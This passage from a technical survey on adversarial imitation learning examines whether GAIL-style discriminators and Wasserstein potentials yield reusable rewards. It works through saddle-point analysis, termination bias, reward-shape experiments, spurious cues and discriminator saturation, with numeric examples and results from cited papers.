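The surrogate reward is then log(1 + μ_E/μ), so it depends on the state-action pair only through the ratio of the two occupancy measures. In the one-state example, the expert takes a₁ 80% of the time. If the learner picks at random, D is 0.385 for a₁ and 0.714 for a₂, so the rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, a gap of 0.62 in favour of a₁.

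Substituting D* into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus 2 log 2. This divergence is zero only when the measures match. The formula assumes equal numbers of expert and learner pairs. Arenz and Neumann (2020) show in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that unequal numbers shift the log-odds by a constant. With three learner pairs for every expert pair, a perfect match gives D = 3/4.

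### The argument that nothing is left

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because at optimality it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

1. Training reaches a saddle point.
2. At the saddle point, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's.
3. The discriminator is optimal, so D = 1/2 everywhere.
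4. The reward is log 2 everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the critic contains no information about the expert.

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the same argument, although the objective they write down includes an entropy term.

The result in step 3 holds only for state-action pairs that the matched policies visit, not everywhere, as Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states. On other pairs, both occupancy measures are zero, and the objective does not constrain D. For example, the pad robot's deterministic expert never presses "stay" off the pad. Early in training the learner does, so the best discriminator gives that pair D = 1 and a reward of 0. If the network still outputs nearly 1 after the learner has stopped pressing "stay" there, the frozen reward is log 2 on the expert's pairs and about 0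 on the rest. A new learner could train on that reward in the original environment. After the rewiring, though, it would press "switch" off the pad forever, as a clone would, and collect log 2 per step.

### With entropy, the critic is not flat

Step 2 fails whenever λ is positive, unless the expert acts uniformly at random. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner identical to the expert, paired with D = 1/2, is not an equilibrium of GAIL's training. The reward is then constant, so the policy can improve its objective only by increasing its entropy, and it drifts away from the expert towards randomness. If λ = 0, this pair is an equilibrium.

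With λ > 0 the saddle point lies elsewhere, and by the duality result the learner's policy there is soft-optimal for the final reward −log D. In the one-state example, let p be the probability that the learner takes a₁. Being soft-optimal means

p/(1 − p) = (D(a₂)/D(a₁))^(1/λ),

with D(a₁) = p/(p + 0.8) and D(a₂) = (1 − p)/(1.2 − p). Solving for p gives these saddle points:

| λ | Learner takes a₁ | D(a₁) | D(a₂) | Reward gap | Gap divided by λ |
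|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 0.431 | 0.663 | 0.431 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 75.9% | 0.487 | 0.546 | 0.115 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 79.6% | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.0136 | 1.36 |
| 0.001 | 79.96% | 0.4999 | 0.5006 | 0.00138 | 1.38 |

At λ = 1 the critic scores a₁ clearly higher, but the learner imitates the expert poorly. As λ falls, the learner's probability of choosing a₁ approaches 80%, and the gap in the critic's scores shrinks roughly in proportion to λ, as λ log 4. As with the squared cost in the previous section, the critic's signal comes from the mismatch between learner and expert that the entropy term causes.

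Dividing the gap by λ undoes the shrinkage, and the last column approaches log 4 = 1.386, the gap that would make the expert soft-optimal at an entropy weight of 1. But this works only with a very accurate discriminator. At λ = 0.001, estimating the gap with a standard error of 10% from fresh samples would take about 160 million pairs each from the expert and the learner. The rescaling is also unnecessary in this example, because the rescaled gap equals the log-odds of the learner's policy, which anyone with the policy can compute directly.

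With several states, the rescaled critic is a shaped version of log π_E, and GAIL's cost ψ determines which one. When the learner's distribution μ nearly matches the expert's μ_E, −log D ≈ log 2 + (μ_E − μ)/(2μ_E). The difference μ_E − μ satisfies the flow equations without their starting term, so the product of (μ_E − μ)/(2μ_E) and any shaping term averages to zero over the expert's state-action pairs. This makes (μ_E − μ)/(2μ_E) the shaped version of λ log π_E with the smallest mean square on those pairs.

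For a pad-robot expert who heads for the pad 71% of the time, subtracting log 2 and dividing by λ gives the following limit as the learner's λ goes to zero:

| | Switch in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled GAIL reward | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The GAIL reward is correctly higher on the pad, but it is also higher for the expert's old button choices. After the rewiring, a robot that starts outside the pad maximises this reward by pressing "switch" and staying where it is. So even a critic that is measured and rescaled perfectly can fail to transfer.

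### Other divergences

GAIL belongs to a family of methods that minimize an f-divergence, which is the average of f(μ_E/μ) under the learner's distribution μ, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Ho and Ermon show how to build a cost regularizer ψ for any f-divergence that comes from a strictly decreasing convex classification loss. Arenz and Neumann review the general result that the optimal critic equals the derivative of f at μ_E/μ.

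*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares four such methods by the reward each computes from ℓ = log(μ_E/μ). The last two columns here show the rewards its formulas give for a perfect match and for the one-state learner that picks at random.

| Method | Divergence | Reward | Reward at a match | Gap when the learner is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + exp ℓ) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
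| AIRL | Backward Kullback–Leibler | ℓ | 0 | 1.39 |
| FAIRL | Forward Kullback–Leibler | −ℓ exp ℓ | 0 | −1.12 |
| GAIL-heuristic | Unnamed | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −0.69 | 0.77 |

Every reward in the table depends only on the ratio, so each becomes constant on the visited pairs when the match is perfect. Changing the divergence does not avoid the problem.

The designer's choice of f does change the reward that remains with entropy regularization. If the critic's reward is ℓ, the one-state learner's odds of taking a₁ settle at 4^(1/(1+λ)) to 1. At λ = 1, the odds are 2 to 1 and the reward gap is log 2, or 0.69. GAIL gives a gap of 0.43 for the same expert and λ. Neither gap matches the 1.386 that explains the expert, and the two differ only because of the choice of f.

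Because FAIRL's gap is negative, its reward initially pushes this learner away from the expert. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, FAIRL rewards the learner for slightly exceeding the expert's visits and penalizes it steeply where the expert visits far more often. This is supposed to make the learner spread out and cover the expert's distribution from outside. Even if that helps training, a critic frozen at this stage would rank the two actions in the wrong order.

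### A reward that outlasts the round

Adversarial rewards go out of date because the ratio μ_E/μ depends on the current learner. Arenz and Neumann point out that this also makes training fragile, since a policy that changes too much in one round is optimizing a reward that no longer applies. Their alternative defines the reward relative to the previous policy and penalizes the new policy for moving away from it. If the discriminator is optimal, each round improves the imitation even when the policy update is large.

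For state-action pairs, a reward of this type is

log(μ_E(s,a)/μ_old(s,a)) + log π_old(a|s),

which the learner maximises together with an entropy bonus of weight 1. AIRL, whose discriminator contains the policy explicitly, optimises such a reward, and Arenz and Neumann show that it is an instance of their method. In the one-state example the two terms add up to log μ_E whatever the old policy was, so the gap is 1.386 from the first round and the learner matches the expert after one full update.

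When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the first term vanishes and log π_E remains. This reward is not constant, and Arenz and Neumann are right that any policy that maximises it together with the entropy bonus matches the expert. It is also the v = 0 reward from the previous section. The reformulation therefore yields a critic that can be used to retrain a learner in the original environment, but without another way to separate reward from shaping, that critic is equivalent to a cloned policy.

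### Whether training gets there

Alternating gradient steps may not find a saddle point even when one exists. Luo and colleagues review earlier proofs about GAIL's convergence. One shows that GAIL converges to a stationary point, where the policy may not match the expert. Others show convergence to the expert, but under strong assumptions, such as linear structure in the environment or a strongly concave objective.

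Their theorem rules out convergence to an exact match with the expert when λ > 0, but it does not rule out convergence to a point nearby. In the one-state example at λ = 0.001, the saddle point is only 0.04 percentage points from the expert. Most of Ho and Ermon's runs had λ = 0, so the theorem does not apply to those runs. A small entropy weight is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of large swings in performance during training.

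As a remedy, Luo and colleagues describe training with two differential equations, one for D and one for the policy, and add a correction to each. In a simplified setting with one-step trajectories, they prove that the learner and discriminator converge to the point where the learner matches the expert, provided they start close enough to it. The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which imitation learning is meant to recover. The practical algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's correction, a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)², and no longer has the convergence guarantee.

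The penalty still helps in practice. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, it raised the average return from 2,087 with GAIL to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. It also improved a later version of GAIL that reuses old data, cutting the distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions by more than half on all five tasks. But it does this by pulling D towards 1/2 even when the two policies differ, which flattens the signal that an engineer reusing the critic would want to keep.

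*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still treats this instability as the field's central difficulty and responds by searching for a better function from ratio to reward. A language model proposes candidate functions as code, and each candidate is used to train a policy. The search keeps the candidates whose policies end up closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. Candidates do not have to come from a divergence, so the method loses theoretical convergence guarantees. The resulting reward outperformed GAIL and the other three hand-designed choices on unseen tasks, but the search selected it for how well it trains a learner and did not test whether it explains the expert.

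### What real discriminators contain

In practice, the discriminator is rarely flat at the end of training. The remaining structure can come from several sources more ordinary than a recovered reward.

The discriminator's reward depends on the learner as well as the expert. Suppose training overshoots, and the learner in the one-state example takes a₁ 95% of the time when we freeze the discriminator. The best discriminator then gives D = 0.54 on a₁ and 0.20 on a₂, so the reward favours a₂ by 1.0, even though the expert still prefers a₁. A frozen discriminator reflects the difference between the expert and one particular learner, so an error in that learner can reverse which action the reward favours.

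Sampling noise has a similar effect. If the learner matches the expert exactly and we draw ten pairs from each, the learner's sample might contain nine a₁'s and the expert's seven. The best discriminator for those samples then gives a₂ a reward 0.81 higher than a₁. The problem is worse in continuous environments, because two samples almost never contain exactly the same pair. A flexible enough network can then output 0 on every recorded expert pair and 1 on every learner pair, even if both samples come from the expert. Its reward would reflect which pairs happened to be in the dataset. Penalties on the discriminator's gradient, a common safeguard, limit this memorisation but make the ratio less exact.

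Training a new learner from scratch on the frozen discriminator is also difficult because the learner starts out acting poorly and visits parts of the environment that the expert never visited and the first learner had long stopped visiting. Arenz and Neumann note that the density ratio is especially hard to estimate in such regions, and the discriminator's output there depends on how its network generalises.

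A nearly flat discriminator does not prove good imitation either. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated robot that plays Klask, a table game in which each player steers a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68, just below the loss from guessing (log 2), yet the learner played badly and drifted passively towards the centre. It commanded the maximum speed of 1 m/s on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's commands stayed within 0.2 m/s. An optimal discriminator could have separated learner from expert almost perfectly by commanded speed alone, so D near 1/2 here reflects a poorly fitted discriminator. The training setup may have contributed, since it froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%.

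Sohm and colleagues then varied only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert situations. The critic's score for expert-like play fell steadily as the distance grew, with a perfect rank correlation, but it stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. They suggest that probing a critic this way could help engineers choose reward terms, and they note that closeness to the ball was one of the terms used to train their expert. The method is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but the test covered only one feature, which the researchers already had reason to suspect. Closeness to the ball would also separate an active player from a passive one, whatever the active player was rewarded for.

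A critic that distinguishes more sharply between actions can mislead in a different way, by rewarding nonsense. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue, with replies as actions. Although the critic gave similar rewards to the expert's and learner's replies, it gave its highest scores to replies made of a word and a question mark, and its lowest to replies made only of question marks. When tested on random sequences of tokens, it also gave high rewards to a few nonsensical ones. A new learner trained on this critic would be rewarded for producing them.

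## Known defects of surrogate rewards

A method that derives its reward from a discriminator D must choose which function converts D's output into a reward and which data D trains on. Poor choices can harm the imitation, the frozen reward, or both. In this section, D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. GAIL used the opposite convention, so its reward of −log D becomes −log(1 − D) here.

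### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

In many tasks, an episode can end early, such as when a simulated walker falls or a reaching arm touches its target. Most reinforcement learning code counts no reward after that point, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. Adding a constant to the reward at each step therefore favours policies with longer episodes if the constant is positive, and shorter ones if it is negative.

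The common surrogate rewards differ in exactly this respect. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, log D is never positive, and the log-odds log D − log(1 − D), which AIRL uses, can have either sign. Suppose a half-trained walker can stumble on for ten steps with D = 0.4 on each, or fall over in a single step with D = 0.1. Suppose also that an arm can reach its target in two steps with D = 0.5, or wave about for eight steps with D = 0.2 before doing so. Without discounting, the returns are:

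| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stumbles on | 5.11 | −9.16 | −4.05 |
| Walker falls at once | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Arm goes straight to the target | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Arm waves about first | 3.17 | −14.26 | −11.09 |

The positive reward keeps the walker upright but makes the arm waste time, while log D stops the arm from wasting time but makes the walker fall. The log-odds reward also makes the walker fall, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so D is below 1/2 almost everywhere and nearly every step has a negative reward.

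The arm's problem can arise even with an optimal discriminator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. The learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's steps, so the optimal discriminator gives it D = 1/2, for a reward of 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The backward step gets no reward. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the direct route, 2.44 for the detour, and 34.8 for moving between states 1 and 2 forever. The direct route has a higher return than the single detour only if γ is below about 0.73.

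On other tasks the bias makes a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 1/2 for every pair, which made the reward constant and required no demonstrations. They used this reward to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. But on two tasks that require speed, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another, −log(1 − D) failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

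The proposed remedy is an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other. In the three-state example, a learner that matches the expert now earns 0.69 on every step, including those after the goal, for a return of 69.3. A learner that takes a single detour earns nothing on the one backward step, so its return is 68.6. With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

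*Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that other researchers could not fully reproduce the results in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. But a much larger study supports *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*'s account of the bias. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five of which end early if the robot falls or drops an object. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when the absorbing state was off, but this advantage disappeared when it was on.

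Another remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps. Orsini and colleagues point out that these rewards are usually interpreted as minimising a divergence between expert and learner, which already assumes equal lengths. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for simulated robots, but found that fixed lengths significantly hurt performance on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. When episodes ended naturally, the log-odds and log D rewards did poorly on those games, probably because they were mostly negative and so encouraged the agents to end the episodes.

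Termination bias also affects later reuse of the reward. The learned value of the absorbing state is part of the reward, so loading the frozen critic into software that stops adding up rewards when an episode ends brings the bias back. For the same reason, a reward that is correct up to a constant suffices for tasks that can end early only if the constant also applies after the episode ends.

### The shape of the reward function

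*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight functions of D on six simulated control tasks. The table gives normalised returns for GAIL trained on five expert trajectories with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Values near 1 mean successful imitation and values near 0 mean failure.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
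|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| D² | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| √D | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| exp(D) | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Log-odds | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| −1/D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

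On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes always run their full length, all eight functions work about equally well. The worst failures are on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode. Much of what looks like an effect of the functions' shape is therefore termination bias. Wang concludes that positive rewards suit typical control tasks and that a bias towards survival may be less widespread than people thought. But none of these tasks rewards the agent for ending an episode quickly, so the experiment could not have reproduced the failure on the robot arm.

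The result for exp(D) shows that a positive reward is not enough. Its value lies between 1 for the worst behaviour and 2.72 for the best, so an agent earns more than a third of the maximum just by staying upright. Wang suspects that this high minimum harms early learning.

How well a surrogate reward works also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the log-odds reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which reuses old experience. The function −1/D partly succeeded with PPO and failed with TD3, while log D failed with both.

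Replacing the classifier with a Wasserstein critic does not solve the sign problem. Zhang and colleagues tested six functions of such a critic's output on three tasks. The three positive functions worked on every task, but the raw output failed on at least one. The Wasserstein objective subtracts the critic's average on the learner's pairs from its average on the expert's. Adding a constant to the critic therefore does not change the objective, so the objective does not determine the sign of the reward.

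With the absorbing state switched on, Orsini and colleagues obtained a very different ranking from Wang's. For demonstrations by trained agents, the log-odds reward did best in every environment and log D was only slightly worse, although both had scored about zero on Ant in Wang's table. GAIL's reward did worse on two tasks, a simulated humanoid and a robot hand turning a pen, but it did best with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail.

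Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because human behaviour may be impossible to match exactly. Their human demonstrators decided when a task was finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. If the agent does something that the expert never does, the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the log-odds reward can become infinite, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward never exceeds log 2. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two environments.

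They also found that FAIRL's reward, −ℓ exp ℓ with ℓ the log-odds, performed much worse than the others. Clipping large values helped, which suggests the exponential term was the cause. Rescaling the networks' inputs often affected performance more than the choice of reward did. Their score was the true return averaged over training, so these rankings reflect how quickly and how well the agents learned to imitate, and give little evidence of whether the learned reward explains the expert.

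The function's shape matters for reuse even if all episodes have the same length. Every function in Wang's table increases with D, so they all rank single steps in the same order, but they can rank whole episodes differently. Suppose one episode has two steps with D = 0.5 each, and another has one step with D = 0.73 and one with D = 0.27. Under −log(1 − D), the uneven episode has the higher total reward, 1.62 compared with 1.39. Under log D, it has the lower total, −1.62 compared with −1.39, and under the log-odds both totals are zero. The demonstrations and the discriminator are the same in all three cases, so the preference between the episodes comes from the designer's choice of function.

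The language-model search described in the previous section chose that function purely for its effect on training. Its result, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* calls DAIL, is

r = ½ σ(ℓ)(tanh ℓ + 1) = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²),

where σ(ℓ) is the logistic function, which turns the log-odds ℓ back into D. The search evaluated 200 candidates in three hours on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders. On that game, the final policy's distance from the expert was 20% smaller than with GAIL, and its normalised return was 12.5% higher.

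During training, most of the learner's pairs had log-odds ℓ between −1 and 0. A tail, which the paper associates with random play, reached about −2. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at ℓ = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%, so DAIL gives almost no reward for near-random behaviour. Two simpler S-shaped functions that fall off more slowly did worse, which supports this explanation.

DAIL's improvement over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised (restricted so that it does not fit its data too closely). Averaged over three games, DAIL beat GAIL when the discriminator was regularised with weight decay, spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty. GAIL did better with no regularisation (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus on the discriminator's output (0.73 against 0.61).

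DAIL does not make the learned reward easier to reuse later. When the learner matches the expert, the reward is 0.25 on every state-action pair they visit, which is as uninformative as GAIL's constant. The reward is also close to zero for all poor actions, so a frozen copy would do little to help an untrained policy distinguish bad actions from worse ones. Because the reward is always positive, it still encourages survival in games that can end early.

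### Rewards fitted to the latest policy

The discriminator trains on the learner's recent behaviour, so once the learner stops making a mistake, that mistake disappears from the data. Fu and colleagues write that the reward can then "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch.

Suppose a walker learns first to stay upright and later to match the expert's stride. By the end, the discriminator's data contain only small differences in stride. A fresh policy will begin by falling over, but the recent data don't train the discriminator to score a fall below a slightly wrong step. Because a neural network's outputs share weights, updates about stride can also change the low score it learned earlier for falling, whereas in a table with one entry per pair that score would not change.

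Dual ascent would not lose the penalty for falling once the falls stopped, because it keeps running totals of past mismatches.

Forgetting does limited harm to imitation. If the learner starts falling again, falls reappear in the data and the discriminator can relearn to penalise them. A frozen reward can't be corrected this way, so forgetting mainly harms retraining.

Fu and colleagues add samples from the previous 20 iterations to the discriminator's training data, which they say helps only somewhat. Late in a run of several hundred iterations, those samples no longer include the mistakes of an untrained policy. Kostrikov and colleagues instead draw the learner's samples from a replay buffer, which stores experience from all the policies seen during training. They did this mainly to reduce interaction with the environment, which their full algorithm cut by a factor of about 10. Orsini and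 colleagues found that the largest possible buffer worked best, so old samples do not rule out good imitation.

Old samples in the buffer change what the learner aims for. Suppose the one-state expert chooses a₁ 80% of the time, and 10% of the discriminator's learner samples come from an early policy that chose at random. The discriminator's output is the same for both actions when a₁ makes up 80% of the whole mixture, which requires the current learner to choose a₁ 83% of the time. If the learner chooses it exactly 80% of the time, the log-odds reward is 0.18 higher for a₁ than for a₂. The old samples thus preserve a signal in the right direction, whereas a discriminator trained only on current samples would provide none. But the size of that signal depends on how many old samples are in the buffer, not on how much the expert values a₁.

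Weighting each old sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it would remove the distortion, and with it the leftover signal. Kostrikov and colleagues left out the weights because they are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, and found the algorithm worked well without them.

Some methods change the reward during training on purpose. In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) train a second agent, the trainer, to set the learner's reward. The trainer's own reward depends on how expert-like the discriminator rates the learner's behaviour. They argue that a learner needs different rewards halfway through training than at the end. If they are right, the final reward suits a learner that is nearly trained, and an untrained one might need the earlier rewards in sequence.

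### Cues that do not matter to the task

The discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the expert's data and the learner's, even one unrelated to the task. Suppose the expert's camera images are slightly brighter than the learner's. At first, the discriminator can tell the two apart by both brightness and the learner's clumsy movements. Once the learner moves as well as the expert, only the difference in brightness remains. The discriminator can then give a low D to every image from the learner, and the learner cannot raise its reward by acting differently.

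The discriminator can learn to recognise the expert by details that are irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) found this problem with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. A GAIL agent could lift a block, but it failed after the researchers added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task. The positions of such objects in the demonstrations gave the discriminator another way to recognise the expert. In a separate test, a strengthened version of GAIL got worse at lifting when the researchers changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations.

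The TRAIL method gives the discriminator examples of differences it should ignore. It takes these from the first frames of an episode, which contain little purposeful behaviour, so any difference there between expert and learner is probably irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on these frames is at least 50%, TRAIL reverses the training objective for them, which pushes the discriminator to unlearn the difference.

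TRAIL also ends episodes early when the learner starts to succeed, so successful behaviour stays much more common in the expert's data than in the learner's. The discriminator can then keep using success to identify the expert. TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four manipulation tasks and was unaffected by the change of gripper colour. GAIL with early stopping alone did worse on all four tasks and failed completely at inserting a block, so comparing early frames was important.

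This remedy removes only the cues that appear in the early frames. If human demonstrators pause before grasping, for example, the discriminator could still use the pause. Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularisation cannot solve the problem, because an irrelevant cue may be systematic and easier to learn than the relevant ones. Strong regularisation could then make the discriminator rely more on the irrelevant cue.

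Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to remove irrelevant cues without examples of them. They assume that the data come from several settings, such as different experts, and that useful features predict the expert equally well in each. For each setting, they multiply the discriminator's output by a number w, measure how quickly the loss changes at w = 1, and penalize the square of this slope. The slope is zero if the discriminator is equally well calibrated in every setting, because a small change in w then brings no improvement.

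On simulated robots, with an algorithm that reuses old experience, the penalty raised GAIL's average return on Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. On HalfCheetah it raised the return from 942 to 2,353, far below the expert's 9,019. These tests do not show whether the gains came from ignoring irrelevant cues or from regularising the discriminator in general. A more direct test was a navigation task in which the experts passed through different intermediate points. The penalty beat the unpenalised method in only 16 of 32 comparisons there, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe its effect as consistently positive.

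A reward that worked well for imitation can also fail with a new agent if it depends on an irrelevant cue. If the discriminator associates a light gripper with the expert, a new robot with a dark gripper may receive low rewards whatever it does. If the new agent can control the cue, it may pursue the cue instead of the task. Ovinnikov and Buhmann illustrate this with a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator rewarded by this classifier might learn to film only the background.

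### Discriminators that are too accurate

A saturated discriminator separates the expert's data from the learner's almost perfectly, and it may give the learner little guidance even if its cues are relevant. Suppose the learner's worst state-action pair has D = 0.001 and its best has D = 0.004. GAIL's rewards for them are about 0.001 and 0.004, a difference easily lost in noise. The log-odds still differ by 1.39, so using them as the reward can restore the gap, but this doesn't guarantee that such small probabilities rank the learner's actions correctly.

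Regularisation makes saturation less likely. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, worked nearly as well. The four easiest tasks needed little or no regularisation, while harder tasks and human demonstrations benefited more. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

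However, a less saturated discriminator does not necessarily produce a better policy. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate in simulation. The discriminator compared the policy's behaviour with a fixed set of trajectories from a stronger policy. The policy's initial success rate was 26.2%. With 100 discriminator updates per round, the discriminator approached 99.8% accuracy, and the policy's success rate was 25.4%. With a weaker discriminator, which was 70% to 80% accurate, the success rate stayed at about 26%.

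Another version used only joint positions as inputs, switched to the log-odds reward and replayed recent samples. Its accuracy was about 78%, and success remained at 26.2%. Zhu and Wang then kept this discriminator recipe and raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00005, and success rose to 68.8%. Making more policy updates per round in a later phase raised it to 76.6%. The runs covered only one task and differed in length and other settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. But they show that the same discriminator recipe can accompany either no improvement or a large one, depending on how the policy is trained.

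Success during training can also mislead. When Zhu and Wang replaced the discriminator's reward with random noise, the success rate of the policy's training episodes still peaked at 42%. They did not evaluate that policy separately, and they warn against treating a temporary rise as evidence of imitation. The opposite case is the robot that played Klask badly while its discriminator's accuracy was close to chance.

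The successful TAD discriminator would also be a doubtful reward for training another agent. It received eight joint positions but no information about the object or the plate. Zhu and Wang note that similar joint positions can accompany different outcomes. In one test episode, the policy put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The best policy succeeded at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but only 58.6% ended in success. A policy trained directly on the stronger policy's action scores showed a similar drop, so the missing object information may not have caused the drop. Even so, a new agent trained on the frozen discriminator could earn a high reward by making the right movements beside the object without picking it up.

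## Wasserstein potentials and transport plans as rewards

A classifier that perfectly separates the expert from the learner does not measure how far apart they are. Suppose an expert always drives at 50 km/h, while one learner always drives at 45 km/h and another at 10 km/h. Both learners have the largest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert, because neither ever drives at the expert's speed. Their Wasserstein distances from the expert are 5 and 40 km/h. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives this sensitivity as a main reason for using the Wasserstein distance, since a learner early in training often visits states that the expert never visited.

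Imitation methods turn the Wasserstein distance into a reward in two ways. Some train a critic that approximates the Wasserstein potential. Others compute the optimal transport plan from the learner's data to the expert's and penalize each of the learner's steps by its share of the transport cost.

### Plans and potentials

The distance depends on a metric d(x,y), which measures how far apart two state-action pairs x and y are. A transport plan T(x,y) gives the amount of probability to move from the learner's pair x to the expert's pair y. Its entries are non-negative and satisfy

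Σ_y T(x,y) = μ(x) and Σ_x T(x,y) = μ_E(y).

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any such plan:

W(μ,μ_E) = min over T of Σ T(x,y) d(x,y).

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, also give the dual form, which replaces the plan with a function f:

W(μ,μ_E) = max over f of Σ f(x)[μ_E(x) − μ(x)], with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x,y) for all x and y.

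A function that satisfies this constraint is 1-Lipschitz: its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. The Wasserstein potential is an f that attains the maximum.

For any transport plan T, the sum in the dual form equals Σ T(x,y)[f(y) − f(x)]. The constraint keeps each bracket at or below d(x,y), so the sum for any allowed f is at most the cost of any plan. It equals the cost of the best plan only if f rises by exactly d(x,y), the most the constraint allows, wherever that plan moves probability from x in the learner's distribution to y in the expert's.

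In the one-state example, the expert takes a₁ 80% of the time. If the distance between the two actions is 1 and the learner picks each action half the time, the optimal transport plan moves 0.3 of the learner's probability from a₂ to a₁, so W = 0.3. The potential is 1 higher on a₁ than on a₂, so the dual form gives the same value, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

### The argument that the potential is a reward

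Xiao and colleagues start from the min–max objective of apprenticeship learning, in which a critic finds the reward that most favours the expert over the learner. They restrict the reward to 1-Lipschitz functions, partly because smooth rewards should be easier to optimise and interpret. The critic's problem is then the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, and its solution is the Wasserstein potential. They call the method Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning (WAIL) and say that its reward remains valid after training, whereas GAIL's becomes constant.

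Xiao and colleagues warn that the potentials may not be valid rewards if the transport cost d is not a metric. The general dual form has two potentials, f for the expert's pairs and g for the learner's, with f(y) + g(x) ≤ d(x,y). If d is a metric, g = −f gives the maximum, so one function is enough. Otherwise, f and g may be unrelated, and then they don't compare the expert and the learner by the same reward. GAIL fits the general form with f = log(1 − D) and g = log D, where D is the probability that a pair came from the learner. Both logarithms are negative, so they satisfy the constraint for any constant, non-negative d.

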